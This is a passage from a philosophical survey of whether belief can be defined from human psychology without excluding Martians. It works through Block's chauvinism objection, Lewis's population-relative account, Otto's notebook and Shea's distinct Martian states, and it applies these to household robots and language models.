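In Block's story, humans meet Martians, trade with them, and find that Martians differ from us about as much as other humans do. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that the underlying psychologies are very different. Block suggests thinking of each mind as the work of a designer, who has to decide which abilities to build in and which to leave to learning. She can use more memory to reduce computation, or the other way round. She can give a reasoner a few axioms and many rules of inference, or the reverse. Humans and Martians differ as if their designers had made these choices as differently as possible while still producing adults who behave in roughly the same way.

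A psychofunctionalist who relies on human psychology has to say that these Martians have no beliefs. Block calls that "crude human chauvinism".

The toy theory gives a simple case. Suppose that a Martian obeys laws 1 to 3 but not law 4. She sees the rain and fetches in the washing, just as the man in the earlier example did. She too had promised everyone a dry summer, but being wrong doesn't bother her, and she tells the neighbours that she made a mistake. The argument about her goes like this:

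1. If psychofunctionalism is true, a creature has beliefs only if it obeys the laws of human psychology that define belief.
2. Law 4 is one of those laws.
3. The Martian does not obey law 4.
4. So if psychofunctionalism is true, the Martian has no beliefs.
5. The Martian believes that it is raining.
6. So psychofunctionalism is false.

Premise 1 assumes that the psychology in question is human. Block thinks this is the natural way to understand psychofunctionalists, though he allows that a psychology of all creatures with minds, if anyone could develop one, would remove the problem. Even "human psychology" is vague, and in a footnote he asks whether such theories should cover only people capable of Weltschmerz, all humans, or all mammals. If some people feel no discomfort at being wrong, and law 4 has to hold of each believer, then those people have no beliefs either. A psychofunctionalist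 could require only that law 4 hold of the believer's species in general, but she would then have to explain why the psychology of other humans allows a calm human to have beliefs when a calm Martian has none.

A psychofunctionalist might reject premise 2 and say that law 4 describes human believers but isn't part of what belief is. The Martian can then still count as having beliefs. But if the psychofunctionalist says the same of every law that can be discovered only in a laboratory, only laws 1 to 3 remain, and the position becomes analytic functionalism.

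Premise 3 is true by stipulation. Whether such Martians exist doesn't matter, because a definition of belief covers any creature that could exist. It would matter if they were impossible, perhaps because any mind that holds on to its beliefs at all must find contrary evidence unpleasant, but experiments on humans could not show that.

Block is more careful about premise 5 than his phrase "crude human chauvinism" suggests. He grants that there may be many versions of the story in which the Martians have no mental states, or in which there is no fact of the matter. He claims only that there are also many versions in which they clearly think and want things. The argument needs only one such version, which is easier to find because the differences he describes are fairly mild, since a creature with many axioms and few rules of inference still draws inferences.

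Block also holds that an absurd consequence counts against a doctrine if there is no independent reason to accept the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. Psychofunctionalists argue that there is good reason to believe theirs, because we learn the nature of things from science, and psychology is the science of mental states. Block replies that the same reasoning fails in physics. Protons and antiprotons have mirror-image roles in physical theory, so a definition of Lewis's kind can't tell them apart, yet they annihilate each other. He concedes that mental states might consist in their causal relations even if protons do not, but respect for science alone doesn't establish that. Similarly, even if science will one day discover what belief is, as it discovered what water is, it doesn't follow that the answer will be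 a causal role.

Block himself thinks that inner workings matter, and the Martian example does not show otherwise. His later paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* repeats the example and defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it (his example is a machine that looks up all its replies in a table). He argues that this view need not be chauvinist, since a theory can exclude some kinds of processing without requiring the human kind.

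### An AI system in the Martian's place

Suppose a household robot detects rain with its camera, works out that the washing is getting wet, and brings it in. When its forecast of a dry summer turns out to be wrong, it corrects the forecast and carries on. Steps 1 to 4 apply to the robot as they did to the Martian, because none of them depends on where a creature comes from or what it is made of. If law 4 is part of the definition, the robot has no beliefs.

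Step 5 is harder to defend. Nobody designed the Martians to resemble us, so if they talk about the rain and run for the washing, the natural explanation is that they have beliefs about both. But engineers may have designed the robot to do what people do, and language models learn from human writing. Block discusses a similar case, a system built to imitate a human being. He says the best explanation of its screams and winces is that its makers designed it to mimic ours, not that it is in pain. More generally, he argues that if the *only* reason to think a system has mental states is that someone built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its underlying processing are reasons to doubt that it has them. So a difference in processing that Block dismisses in a Martian can count against a robot.

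In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because otherwise humans would have been inexplicably lucky to get consciousness when similar creatures elsewhere did not. They argue that this default does not apply to anything designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness, which in their view includes a broad class of present and near-future robots. They therefore reject the principle that we should apply the same tests to aliens and robots.

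Their subject is consciousness, and the point may not carry over to belief. If belief is a hidden state and behaviour is only a sign of it, then something that copies the behaviour may lack the state. But if having beliefs is just obeying laws 1 to 3, then a robot that obeys them across a wide range of situations has beliefs, whatever its makers were trying to do. Similarly, a spy who learns French to pass as a Frenchwoman does speak French, even though she hasn't become French. So nobody can use mimicry to show that the robot lacks beliefs without first taking a side on what belief is.

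The worry about mimicry doesn't apply to every machine. A robot that learned to run a warehouse by trial and error, without human examples, would not be mimicking anyone. If it obeyed laws 1 to 3, the case for saying it has beliefs would be closer to the case for the Martian.

People may also react differently to aliens and robots. An essay published by Closer To Truth predicts that when aliens land and start to trade their science for our beetles and ferns, only a few philosophers will wonder whether they have thoughts. The essay notes that robots already talk to us, perhaps better than those aliens will. People's hesitation to attribute thoughts to robots might be evidence about belief if it comes from knowing how robots came to talk, but not if it comes only from robots being familiar and aliens being exciting.

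### Schwitzgebel's aliens

Unlike Block's Martians, whose psychology both sides have studied, Eric Schwitzgebel's aliens arrive before anyone knows how their minds work. One of them, Alpha-1 in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), says that there is beer in the fridge, goes there for one when thirsty, and would be surprised to find none. Schwitzgebel thinks this pattern of acting and reacting should be enough for us to say that Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge, whatever internal processes produce it.

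Schwitzgebel's *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024) gives a fuller account of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer from Alpha Centauri. He enjoys eating whole oak trees and napping at the bottom of lakes, but otherwise fits easily into American life. Does he believe that taxes are due on April 15? He files returns by that date and gets anxious when a client might miss it. If he hears somebody filed on April 1, he concludes that she was not late. Schwitzgebel also stipulates that Rudolfo is conscious and feels sincere when he tells people the deadline.

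Schwitzgebel then asks the defender of a deep account whether we need to dissect Rudolfo, scan him or measure his reaction times to find out whether he believes that taxes are due on April 15. If not, the right dispositions are enough to guarantee the right architecture, and the architectural requirement adds nothing. If so, we don't yet know whether Rudolfo believes it, even though he is busy reminding his clients. Schwitzgebel thinks the second answer violates common sense and misses what we care about when we say what people believe.

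The first half of this dilemma doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant to belief. People knew that their buckets held water long before anyone could test for hydrogen, but that doesn't make hydrogen irrelevant to being water. Similarly, a defender of a deep account could say that we don't need to scan Rudolfo because behaviour as rich as his is excellent evidence of the right architecture. The architecture would still be what made him a believer, and a scan could still show that he wasn't one.

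To block this reply, Schwitzgebel needs an alien whose architecture we know to be wrong. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* describes one. While snooping on our internet, the alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and exclaims in its own language. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it would think less of anyone who wore them. Inside, it is as different from us as a creature with these reactions could be. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. The defender can't reply that its behaviour is evidence of the right architecture, because we already know its architecture is wrong. This makes the argument much the same as Block's, and it depends on the same judgement that the alien has beliefs.

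Schwitzgebel's 2022 post presents another dilemma, about how much a theory of stored representations should require. If a creature counts as storing a representation whenever it has the right dispositions, the theory is just dispositionalism. If the theory requires specific architectural features, it runs a greater risk of being wrong about humans as well as aliens. For example, a theory that requires a separate inner sentence for each belief would fail for humans, the creatures it started from, if they don't store beliefs that way.

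Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't carry over directly to AI systems, because Rudolfo is conscious by stipulation and Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of what it is to believe something. On his view, a robot that behaved like Rudolfo but experienced nothing would be a borderline believer at best. His argument rules out the robot's different architecture as a reason to deny that it has beliefs, but not its lack of experience.

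### Accepting that Martians have no beliefs

A defender of the human-centred view can accept step 4 and deny step 5. On Putnam's view, the liquid that only looks and tastes like water isn't water, and it isn't chauvinist to say so. Similarly, the Martian may have a state that does for her what belief does for us but isn't belief.

Block also challenges his opponents by asking whether, if we deny that Martians believe their own scientific results, Martians should deny that we learn from their textbooks. This reply lets the defender say yes. If the Martian word for belief picks out the state that Martians have, then Martians speak truly in their language when they say that humans lack it, and we speak truly in ours when we say that Martians lack belief.

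Schwitzgebel replies that we would soon stop caring about the narrower word. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has exactly the same dispositions but a different architecture, so we say that Jordan "schmelieves" it. You would want a word for what they have in common, for example when choosing gifts for them. Schwitzgebel proposes "lululieve". We would use that word for new acquaintances, since we rarely know anything about their architecture, and it would be more useful for most purposes. He concludes that "lululieve" means what we meant by "believe" all along, or what we should have meant.

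Schwitzgebel's argument better supports a conclusion about what "belief" ought to mean than one about what it does mean. Sailors who found both water and Putnam's other liquid might want one word for anything that quenched their thirst, but chemists would still need a word for water. The argument shows what "believe" means only if people use it as the sailors would use their word. In the comments under his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel concedes that if the representational theory Mandelbaum defends turned out to describe the cognitive architecture perfectly, it would create a new "reference magnet" for "belief", a division in nature so clear that the word would tend to refer to it. He thinks this would weaken his argument, though maybe not destroy it. So even on his view, what "belief" ought to mean depends somewhat on what cognitive scientists find.

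His argument also creates a problem for his own view of machines. Schwitzgebel suggests saying that a robot with the right behaviour but no conscious experience "believes*" things, with an asterisk to mark the missing experience. He predicts that people will find the asterisk hard to pronounce and will eventually drop it, so that "belief" comes to cover robots too. But if we should choose the more useful word when systems differ in architecture, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also do so when they differ in consciousness. He says that we care more about inner experience than about architecture, but he also admits that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

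The comparison with water also raises a problem for the defender. Philosophers accept Putnam's view partly because, when they imagine the other liquid, they judge that it isn't water. But when they imagine the Martian, many of them judge that she has beliefs. A defender who trusts the first judgement and dismisses the second needs a reason for treating them differently. Perhaps the reason is that chemistry independently supports the judgement about water. Psychology would then have to support a human-centred account of belief in the same way, and it is not clear that six laws about how people acquire and change their beliefs are enough.

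### What the Martians are evidence of

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question an earlier step in the argument. In *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again*, they observe that since the 1960s many philosophers have required any theory of cognition to make room for aliens and artificial minds that nobody has yet found or built. They argue that present evidence gives us no reason to accept this requirement, though future discoveries or inventions might. An early example of the assumption is Block and Fodor's 1972 paper *What Psychological States Are Not*, which opens with the remark that, for all anyone can tell, two different creatures often share a type of mental state.

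Polger and Shapiro's point works well against anyone who treats science fiction as data, but it doesn't protect every psychofunctionalist. Someone who only describes how human belief works can ignore Martians. But someone who says that *to believe* is to obey certain laws implies that Martians who don't obey those laws believe nothing, so she can't object when critics ask whether that is true.

AI systems also exist, so nobody can dismiss them as imaginary. Polger and Shapiro accept this but don't think large language models should change our theories. The models' abilities are well within what theorists of the late 1960s and early 1970s anticipated, and arrived rather later than those theorists expected. Because those theorists foresaw machines that could talk, they required more than talk for cognitive states, namely that a whole psychological theory be true of the system. Polger and Shapiro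 argue that language models do not yet meet that standard. Whether the standard is chauvinist depends on the theory. The toy theory's first three laws, for example, also form a package, and a Martian can satisfy them.

What, then, is the intuition about Martians evidence of? It is good evidence of how people would use the word "belief". It is weaker evidence of anything beyond that, partly because of how philosophers tell the stories. Block's Martians read novels and go to films, and Rudolfo *enjoys* oak trees. A reader who accepts these descriptions has already accepted that the aliens have minds. Block seems aware of the problem, since he puts words like "enjoy" and "learn" in quotation marks when he imagines Martians wondering about us. He also warns against treating intuitions as bedrock. People once found it obvious that the Earth did not move, and most people think that "The horse raced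 past the barn fell" is ungrammatical, though it isn't. (It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell.)

The intuition differs for belief and for pain. Block describes twins who are functionally alike, although one has worn lenses since birth that swap red and green. It seems possible that red things look to one twin as green things look to the other. But Block finds it hard to see how two people could be functionally alike if they differed only in that one believed p and not q, and the other believed q and not p, since the difference would show up in their behaviour in some circumstances. He concludes that belief seems to depend on functional organisation in a way that the felt quality of experience does not. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, reports that some people draw a similar distinction about a robot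 whose "brain" is the population of China, linked by telephone. They grant that the system has beliefs and desires, since the robot moves around and changes things as if it had purposes, but insist that it feels nothing.

It is easier to be confident that the Martian has beliefs than that she is in pain, because once she draws the right inferences and acts on them, there seems to be little left that she could lack. But denying that she has beliefs is also less serious than denying that she is in pain. If she is hurting, a theory on which she has only a similar state called "schmain" misses her suffering. A theory on which she only "schmelieves" that it is raining may miss nothing except our usual way of classifying mental states. So the intuition that she shares our state is more reliable for belief than for pain, but it may be tracking our own classification.

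The same distinction helps interpret a remark Block made about AI. In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, thought the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Block responded that every system we are sure is sentient processes information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, takes the remark to mean that we should attribute mental properties only to beings with organs that work this way. But Block was talking about sentience. Someone can think that LaMDA's lack of electrochemical processing is a reason to doubt that it feels anything, and still think it chauvinist to deny that a creature has beliefs because its psychology is unlike ours.

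### Letting Martians in without letting in everything

The obvious way to admit the Martian is to drop law 4. Block thinks that a definition loose enough to avoid chauvinism will be liberal. His best-known example is an earlier version of the China case. He imagines a billion people with two-way radios who control an artificial body for an hour, each following a simple instruction for responding to a certain signal. Together they reproduce your functional organisation as common sense describes it. A definition based on common sense then attributes your mental states to the system. Block doubts that it has any, especially feelings.

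He finds the same difficulty with the inputs and outputs that a functional definition has to describe. If the outputs are movements of arms and legs, the definition excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes and creatures that act on things with magnetic fields. If inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, it excludes every machine without neurons. Describing outputs as actions, such as "punching the offending person", would include all of these but would bring mental words back into a definition that was supposed to avoid them.

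The remaining option is to say only that there are inputs and outputs, without specifying what they are. Block replies by imagining a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and rearranges its finances until they have the same functional organisation as he does. The inputs and outputs are flows of credits and debits, and one internal state might be the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. By this definition, Bolivia's economy would have a mind. Block says that if anything is certain about the mind-body problem, it is that the economy of Bolivia could not have mental states.

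Block also argues more generally that no physical description of inputs and outputs will fit all and only creatures with minds. In his example, a fire has left you so badly burned that you can communicate only by changing your brain waves, thinking an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull one for a dash. Your brain is then part of your output device. Functionalists say that mental states can have indefinitely many physical forms. If they are right, outputs can too, and no such description will work. Block doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, but he thinks it leaves functionalists with the burden of showing how such a description could be possible.

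Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest meeting this burden by describing inputs and outputs "at arm's length", in terms of their connection with things in the environment. For law 3, it then matters only that the washing ends up indoors, not whether an arm, a tentacle or a magnetic field put it there. This admits the Martian and the household robot but excludes Bolivia's economy, because the balance of payments has no natural connection with rain or washing.

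A system that handles only text is a harder case. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* considers a sealed room that gives sensible answers to written questions in Chinese. It concludes that the room doesn't understand the language, because it can respond to the word for a book but not to an actual book. The chapter grants that if the room were connected by radio to a robot that walks about and handles books, the combined system would understand. By that standard, a language model with no cameras or limbs would have no beliefs about rain, however well it discussed the subject. A critic could call this standard chauvinist too, because the model's words are connected to rain through the people who wrote its training text and the people who read its answers and act on them. Functionalists who want to use the arm's-length definition have to say how direct the connection must be.

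## Attempts to define belief from human science without excluding Martians

A psychofunctionalist who is moved by Block's argument can still use science to define belief. She could keep law 4, which covers the discomfort of being wrong, but change how the definition uses it. She could also loosen the role a state has to play, or drop the requirement that the Martian's states be beliefs. Philosophers have tried all three and reached different verdicts on the calm Martian, who brings in the washing and doesn't mind that her forecast was wrong.

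### Two readings of one definition

Suppose Tom takes a drug that lowers most people's blood pressure but not his. The sentence "Tom takes a drug that lowers blood pressure" is false if it means that the drug lowers Tom's own blood pressure, but true if it means that he takes a drug that lowers blood pressure in people generally.

Austen Clark (1986), in *Psychofunctionalism and Chauvinism*, argues that functional definitions have a related ambiguity, which he calls an ambiguity of scope. He thinks the case against psychofunctionalism, which he names the "argument from science fiction", is plausible only because of this ambiguity. On one reading, the definition denies minds to every creature of which the chosen theory is false, and Clark agrees that this is chauvinistic. The other reading allows such creatures to have minds.

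The toy theory can be used to reconstruct the two readings, though the symbols here are not Clark's. T(R, S, y) means that laws 1 to 4 hold of the relations R and S in y, where y can be one creature or a whole group. This notation leaves out the variables for discomfort and rationalisation. The sign ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if".

> Chauvinistic reading: x believes that p ↔ ∃R ∃S [T(R, S, x) ∧ R(x, p)]
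>
> Tolerant reading: x believes that p ↔ ∃R ∃S [T(R, S, humans) ∧ R(x, p)]

On the chauvinistic reading, a creature believes that it is raining if two relations obey the four laws *in that creature* and it stands in the first relation to the proposition that it is raining. On the tolerant reading, the two relations have to obey the four laws *in humans*. The laws then only identify the relation, much as we can identify a drug by its effect on most people's blood pressure. The creature has to stand in that relation to the proposition, but the laws need not hold of the creature.

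On the chauvinistic reading, the calm Martian has no beliefs, because law 4 is false of her. On the tolerant reading, whether she has beliefs depends on what R is. A chemist can identify Tom's drug without mentioning blood pressure, and so can check that Tom took it. We similarly need a way to identify R without mentioning the four laws. If R is a pattern of neural firing, a Martian without neurons doesn't stand in R to anything. If R is the four-law role itself, standing in R is the same as obeying the laws, and the two readings are equivalent. R also has to be a fairly natural relation. Otherwise someone could choose a relation that matches belief among humans but also holds between every Martian and every proposition, and Martians would believe everything.

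The tolerant reading therefore helps only if R lies somewhere between the neurons and the role. One candidate is a stored representation that the creature can use in reasoning and planning, which the Martian could have. Humans feel uneasy when evidence goes against such a representation, but on this view the unease comes from something else in the human mind rather than from the belief itself. So the Martian and the household robot both believe that it is raining.

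Block's argument assumed that psychofunctionalism requires a creature to obey the laws of human psychology in order to have beliefs. The tolerant reading rejects that premise and uses law 4 only to help psychologists find belief in humans. Belief itself is whatever they find. They still have to decide how much to include in R. If storing a representation were enough, a tape in a vault would have beliefs. If the representation has to be available for inference and action, then something very like laws 2 and 3 applies to the creature, and the definition moves closer to the analytic functionalist's. And if psychologists discovered that R requires sentence-like representations, a Martian who thought entirely in maps would have no beliefs, even on the tolerant reading.

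### The madman and the hydraulic Martian

David Lewis wanted to allow for another sort of exception. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he describes a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no desire to be rid of it. Lewis also describes a Martian who dislikes being pinched as much as humans do, but who has inflatable, fluid-filled cavities where humans have neurons. A theory that identifies pain with a human brain state can cover the madman but not the Martian, and simple functionalism can cover only the Martian.

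Lewis answers that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain *for the appropriate population*. The madman is in the state that plays this role in most humans, and the Martian is in the state that plays it in most Martians. Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists four criteria that Lewis thought might make a population appropriate: it is ours, since the word "pain" is ours; the creature belongs to it; the creature is not exceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species. An ordinary human meets all four as a member of the human population. The Martian, as a member of the Martian population, fails only the first, and the madman, as a human, fails only the third.

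Lewis first applied this to pain, then extended it to belief and desire in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983). He had earlier asked how to work out the attitudes of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. He now thought this was the wrong question unless Karl was the only one of his kind. Karl might believe himself a fool even though nobody would guess it from the facts about him alone, because he is in the state that amounts to that belief in people generally.

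Lewis compares this to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose one 58C is made with a defect, so that it can get into this state but the state lacks its usual causes and effects. Nobody would have a reason to connect the state with the number by looking at that calculator alone. Lewis thinks we would still say, rightly, that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in normal 58Cs.

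Lewis's method replaces "humans" in the formula for the tolerant reading with "most members of x's kind". This solves a problem from the previous section, where a strict law 4 seemed to leave people without beliefs if they feel no discomfort at being wrong. On Lewis's method they have beliefs, because they are in the states that obey law 4 in most other humans.

But none of Block's Martians minds being wrong, so no relation obeys law 4 in most of them, and on the strict version of the toy theory the whole species has no beliefs. Defining belief relative to a population accommodates physical differences like those of Lewis's Martian, but not the psychological differences of Block's Martians. Lewis could accept this limit because he built the role from platitudes, which the calm Martian satisfies. A psychofunctionalist who borrows his method but keeps law 4 gets an odd result. If two calm Martians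 are exactly alike inside, but one comes from a calm species and the other from a species that is usually uneasy about its mistakes, only the second believes that it is raining.

Lewis knew that his view made a person's attitudes depend partly on other people. He thought any theory of this general sort must deal with two conflicting intuitions. One is that a mental state can sometimes fail to play its usual role, as in the defective calculator. The other is that whether Karl feels pain or desires fame should not depend on what causes what in somebody else. Lewis saw no way to respect both fully, so he offered a compromise that allows exceptions but requires them to be rare.

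If the madman is in pain only because of what his state does in other people, it seems that someone could relieve his pain by killing them, as the title of Schwitzgebel's post, *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, suggests. Lewis has at least a partial defence in the *Postscripts*, where Karl's kind includes some of the people who might have existed or might have been different, as well as those who actually exist. Killing actual people would not remove the merely possible ones. This defence works only if there is a principled way to say which possible people count, because a theorist who can choose them freely can get almost any answer.

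Edward Elliott raises a more technical objection in a draft called *Of Mice and Madmen*. Statistics about a large population hardly depend on any one member, so a scheme that interprets one person absurdly and everyone else sensibly can fit the population about as well as a scheme that interprets everyone sensibly. Elliott argues that on Lewis's account, for any person and any consistent set of beliefs and desires, some scheme that assigns that set to that person probably fits as well as any other. It would then be indeterminate what anyone believes, even about whether they have a head.

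Lewis could answer that a scheme should not single people out. He suggests identifying attitudes with *partial* physical states, which many individuals can share, so that an absurd interpretation of one person's state would also apply to everyone else in that state. How well this works depends on how often different brains share the same partial state. In a footnote, Lewis allows that human hardware might vary so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been, in which case relativity to a population would make little difference.

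### Which kind does an AI system belong to?

The 58C calculator is an artefact, so Lewis evidently didn't think that a kind had to be a biological species. A household robot could belong to a product line, as the 58C did. If a fault stopped one robot from bringing in the washing when it registered rain, it could still count as believing that it was raining under Lewis's method.

Copies of a single AI model suit the method better than humans do. They have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so the same pattern of activity can recur exactly in thousands of copies. That makes Elliott's gerrymandered schemes harder to construct. But separately trained networks can learn the same task using quite different internal patterns, so we may learn nothing about a pattern in one network by studying the same pattern in another.

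Lewis's method runs into trouble with models that are partly alike. Suppose a company makes a model for robots in which a certain pattern plays the role of believing that it is raining. Another company retrains the model for garden work. In the retrained version, dry soil produces the same pattern, which makes the robot turn on the sprinkler. If the robot's kind includes everything derived from the original model, the robot believes that it is raining and, like Lewis's madman, is in a state that doesn't play its usual role. If its kind is the gardening version, it believes that the soil is dry. The second answer is far more natural, but Lewis's method gives the first if the family of derived models is large and the gardening robots are few.

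Lewis did not expect his criteria to settle every case. If it is unclear which broader or narrower kind Karl belongs to, and the choice affects his attitudes, Lewis says those attitudes are indeterminate. We can then credit Karl with only the attitudes that all the competing schemes assign him or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. The gardening robot has no belief about the weather or the soil under the first option and has both beliefs under the second, although only the one about the soil helps anybody predict what the sprinkler will do.

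The genocide problem could also arise without violence. Suppose the makers sent new software to every robot except one that had lost its connection. Most of its kind would now work differently, so its beliefs might have changed even though nothing inside it had. Anyone compiling Chalmers's thought log for that robot would therefore need to track changes in the other robots too.

### Looser roles and Otto's notebook

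The simplest way to count the Martian as having beliefs is to make the role less detailed by dropping law 4 and similar laws. Block worried that such a loose definition implies that nations and economies have minds. Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that it also implies that notebooks can contain beliefs.

The notebook comes from a 1998 paper by Andy Clark (a different philosopher from Austen Clark) and David Chalmers. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. As *The What And Where Of Mental States* retells the story, she recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that even before Otto opened the notebook, he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, just as Inga believed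 it before she searched her memory. According to Drayson's *Extended Cognition and the Metaphysics of Mind*, they claim more generally that features of the environment can partly make up a belief when they play the right sort of role in driving a person's thinking.

They meant this as a modest claim, and required that Otto have the notebook constantly to hand and trust what he finds in it. Sprevak thinks that functionalists can't stop there. His argument goes roughly like this:

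1. If functionalism is true, the role of belief has to be loose enough for a creature organised very differently from humans to have beliefs.
2. One such creature is an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head.
3. Otto's notebook does for Otto what the ink marks do for the alien, except that it is outside his head.
4. The location of a state makes no difference to its functional role.
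5. So if functionalism is true, the entries in Otto's notebook are beliefs.

The same reasoning also applies to an alien that might be born with ink marks it has never consulted, as humans may be born with some knowledge they have not yet used. If those marks are beliefs, then perhaps Otto also believes everything in an encyclopedia he has bought but never opened. Sprevak finds this result so implausible that he takes it as a reason to reject functionalism. Other philosophers accept a milder version. Wheeler calls it more or less received wisdom that functionalism is closely connected to the idea that minds extend beyond the skin, and he discusses a position called "extended functionalism" that embraces the connection.

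The toy theory shows how the entries in Otto's notebook can qualify as beliefs. Otto sees the museum's address on a poster and writes it down, which looks like law 1. He reads the entry together with another one, that anything on 53rd Street is a short walk from his hotel, and concludes that the museum is a short walk away, as law 2 requires. He wants to see the exhibition, so he sets off, as in law 3. Law 4 might not have excluded the notebook anyway, since Otto could be upset to learn that an entry was wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's law that a belief grows stronger if left alone would do better at excluding it, since a written entry doesn't grow stronger. But the calm Martian breaks that law too, so it also excludes her.

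But premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Otto has to see the entry in his notebook. By law 1, seeing it causes him to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, which suggests that until then he believed only that he could find the address in the notebook. If some mechanism passes the contents of the alien's ink marks straight to its reasoning, the marks and the notebook have different roles, and a loose definition could distinguish them. If the alien reads the marks with a sort of inner eye, the roles are more alike, but it is less obvious that the marks are beliefs. Clark and Chalmers would say that the extra belief about the notebook needlessly complicates the explanation of Otto's walk, because he consults the notebook as automatically as Inga consults her memory.

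In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham denies that common-sense functionalism implies that minds extend into notebooks, and criticises Sprevak's argument as well as Andy Clark's. One reason to think it has no such implication is that ordinary people distinguish between believing something and knowing where to look it up. If that distinction is a platitude, it belongs in the analytic functionalist's theory along with laws 1 to 3. Adding it would not exclude the calm Martian, who doesn't have to look up whether it is raining.

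Another response is to doubt that such an alien could evolve. A blog post, *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), complains that arguments about the extended mind regularly rely on creatures like this one. Evolution may well never produce a brain full of ink marks, but engineers have produced something close to it. The agents in Smallville, the simulated town, kept their memories as English sentences in a record outside the language model. The record is like the alien's ink marks if it counts as part of the agent, and like Otto's notebook if the agent is just the language model. So defining belief by a loose role doesn't by itself settle whether these agents have beliefs, because we also have to decide what counts as part of the agent.

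### Martian states that are not beliefs

Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, thinks that Sprevak goes wrong at the first step by conflating what makes a state psychological with what makes it a belief. Psychologists might discover that human beliefs are directly available to consciousness, or that people form them by deliberate judgement. If Sprevak is right, no functionalist may include such discoveries in the role that defines belief, because they might exclude Martians. Shea replies that the functionalist's reasons for allowing that Martians have minds support a generous account of psychological states, but don't show that Martians have beliefs.

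Shea's reason is that functionalists define mental states together, by their relations to one another. A creature organised very differently from us would have its own set of interrelated states, and we would have no particular reason to expect one of them to correspond to belief.

The toy theory can be split in this way. The human set contains belief, desire, discomfort and rationalisation, related by all four laws. The calm Martian has states that obey laws 1 to 3, and suppose she also obeys a law that evidence against a proposition makes her drop it calmly. She then has two attitudes defined by this set of laws, which might be called M-belief and M-desire. Both are genuine psychological states, but she M-believes that it is raining rather than believing it.

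Notebook entries don't count as beliefs on this view because an entry may not have the right relations to Otto's desires, perceptions and intentions to be a human belief. It has no relations to the psychological states of Martians, so it can't count as a belief on that basis either. Shea concludes that few if any human beliefs are outside the head. Sprevak could ask about an alien whose mind was just like Otto's apart from the ink. If its ink marks are psychological states of some alien type, then by the same reasoning about location, Otto's entries seem to be states of that type too. But Shea could accept this and still deny that they are beliefs.

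Shea answers one form of the chauvinism objection. A psychofunctionalist who adopts his distinction no longer has to say that the Martians' mental lives are empty, or that their science and trade are the work of creatures without minds. That suggestion is surely part of what makes Block's example shocking. But Block's argument also had a premise about belief in particular, that the Martian believes that it is raining, and Shea's view implies that this may well be false. On that premise, he sides with the defender from the previous section who accepts that Martians have no beliefs.

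Whether this makes the theory chauvinist, on Block's definition, depends on whether Martians really have beliefs. Shea gives a reason to be less sure that they do. People who hear about the Martians may be responding to the fact that they obviously have minds, and using "belief" because it is the nearest word. That explanation works better for a Martian with a very alien psychology than for the calm Martian, who differs from us only in how she takes being wrong. It would be surprising if people who called her state a belief meant only that she had a mind.

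The distinction also moves an old difficulty to the account of what makes a state psychological at all. A functionalist who uses the distinction needs that account to include every Martian but exclude Bolivia's economy. The detailed account of belief, meanwhile, has to fit all humans. If it makes deliberate judgement part of the role, it may leave out the beliefs that people pick up without thinking, or those of small children. Lewis's method could help by requiring only that the state play the role in most humans.

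A household robot would be classified much like the Martian. It could have psychological states if it met the general standard, but its attitude to the rain would probably belong to its own type. A robot of a different design might have yet another type of attitude.

The most practical problem arises when minds of different types disagree. Suppose a farmer believes that it will rain tomorrow, and the calm Martian M-believes that it won't. They argue and bet on it, and the farmer loses. We would naturally say that they disagreed and that the Martian was right. For that to be true, there must be an attitude that both can take to the same proposition and that is close enough to belief for one of them to have been mistaken. Shea's distinction allows for such an attitude, but it can't be belief as he defines it, so someone still has to say what it is.

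## The view that inner workings do not matter to belief

When the calm Martian wins her bet with the farmer, he will probably say that she believed it would stay dry. Many philosophers think that he is right, and that he can be right without knowing anything about her inner workings. On these views, having a belief depends on what a creature tends to do, infer and perhaps feel, or on how well someone could make sense of the creature. Psychologists may find out how humans manage to have beliefs, but their findings could not show that the Martian has none.

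### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

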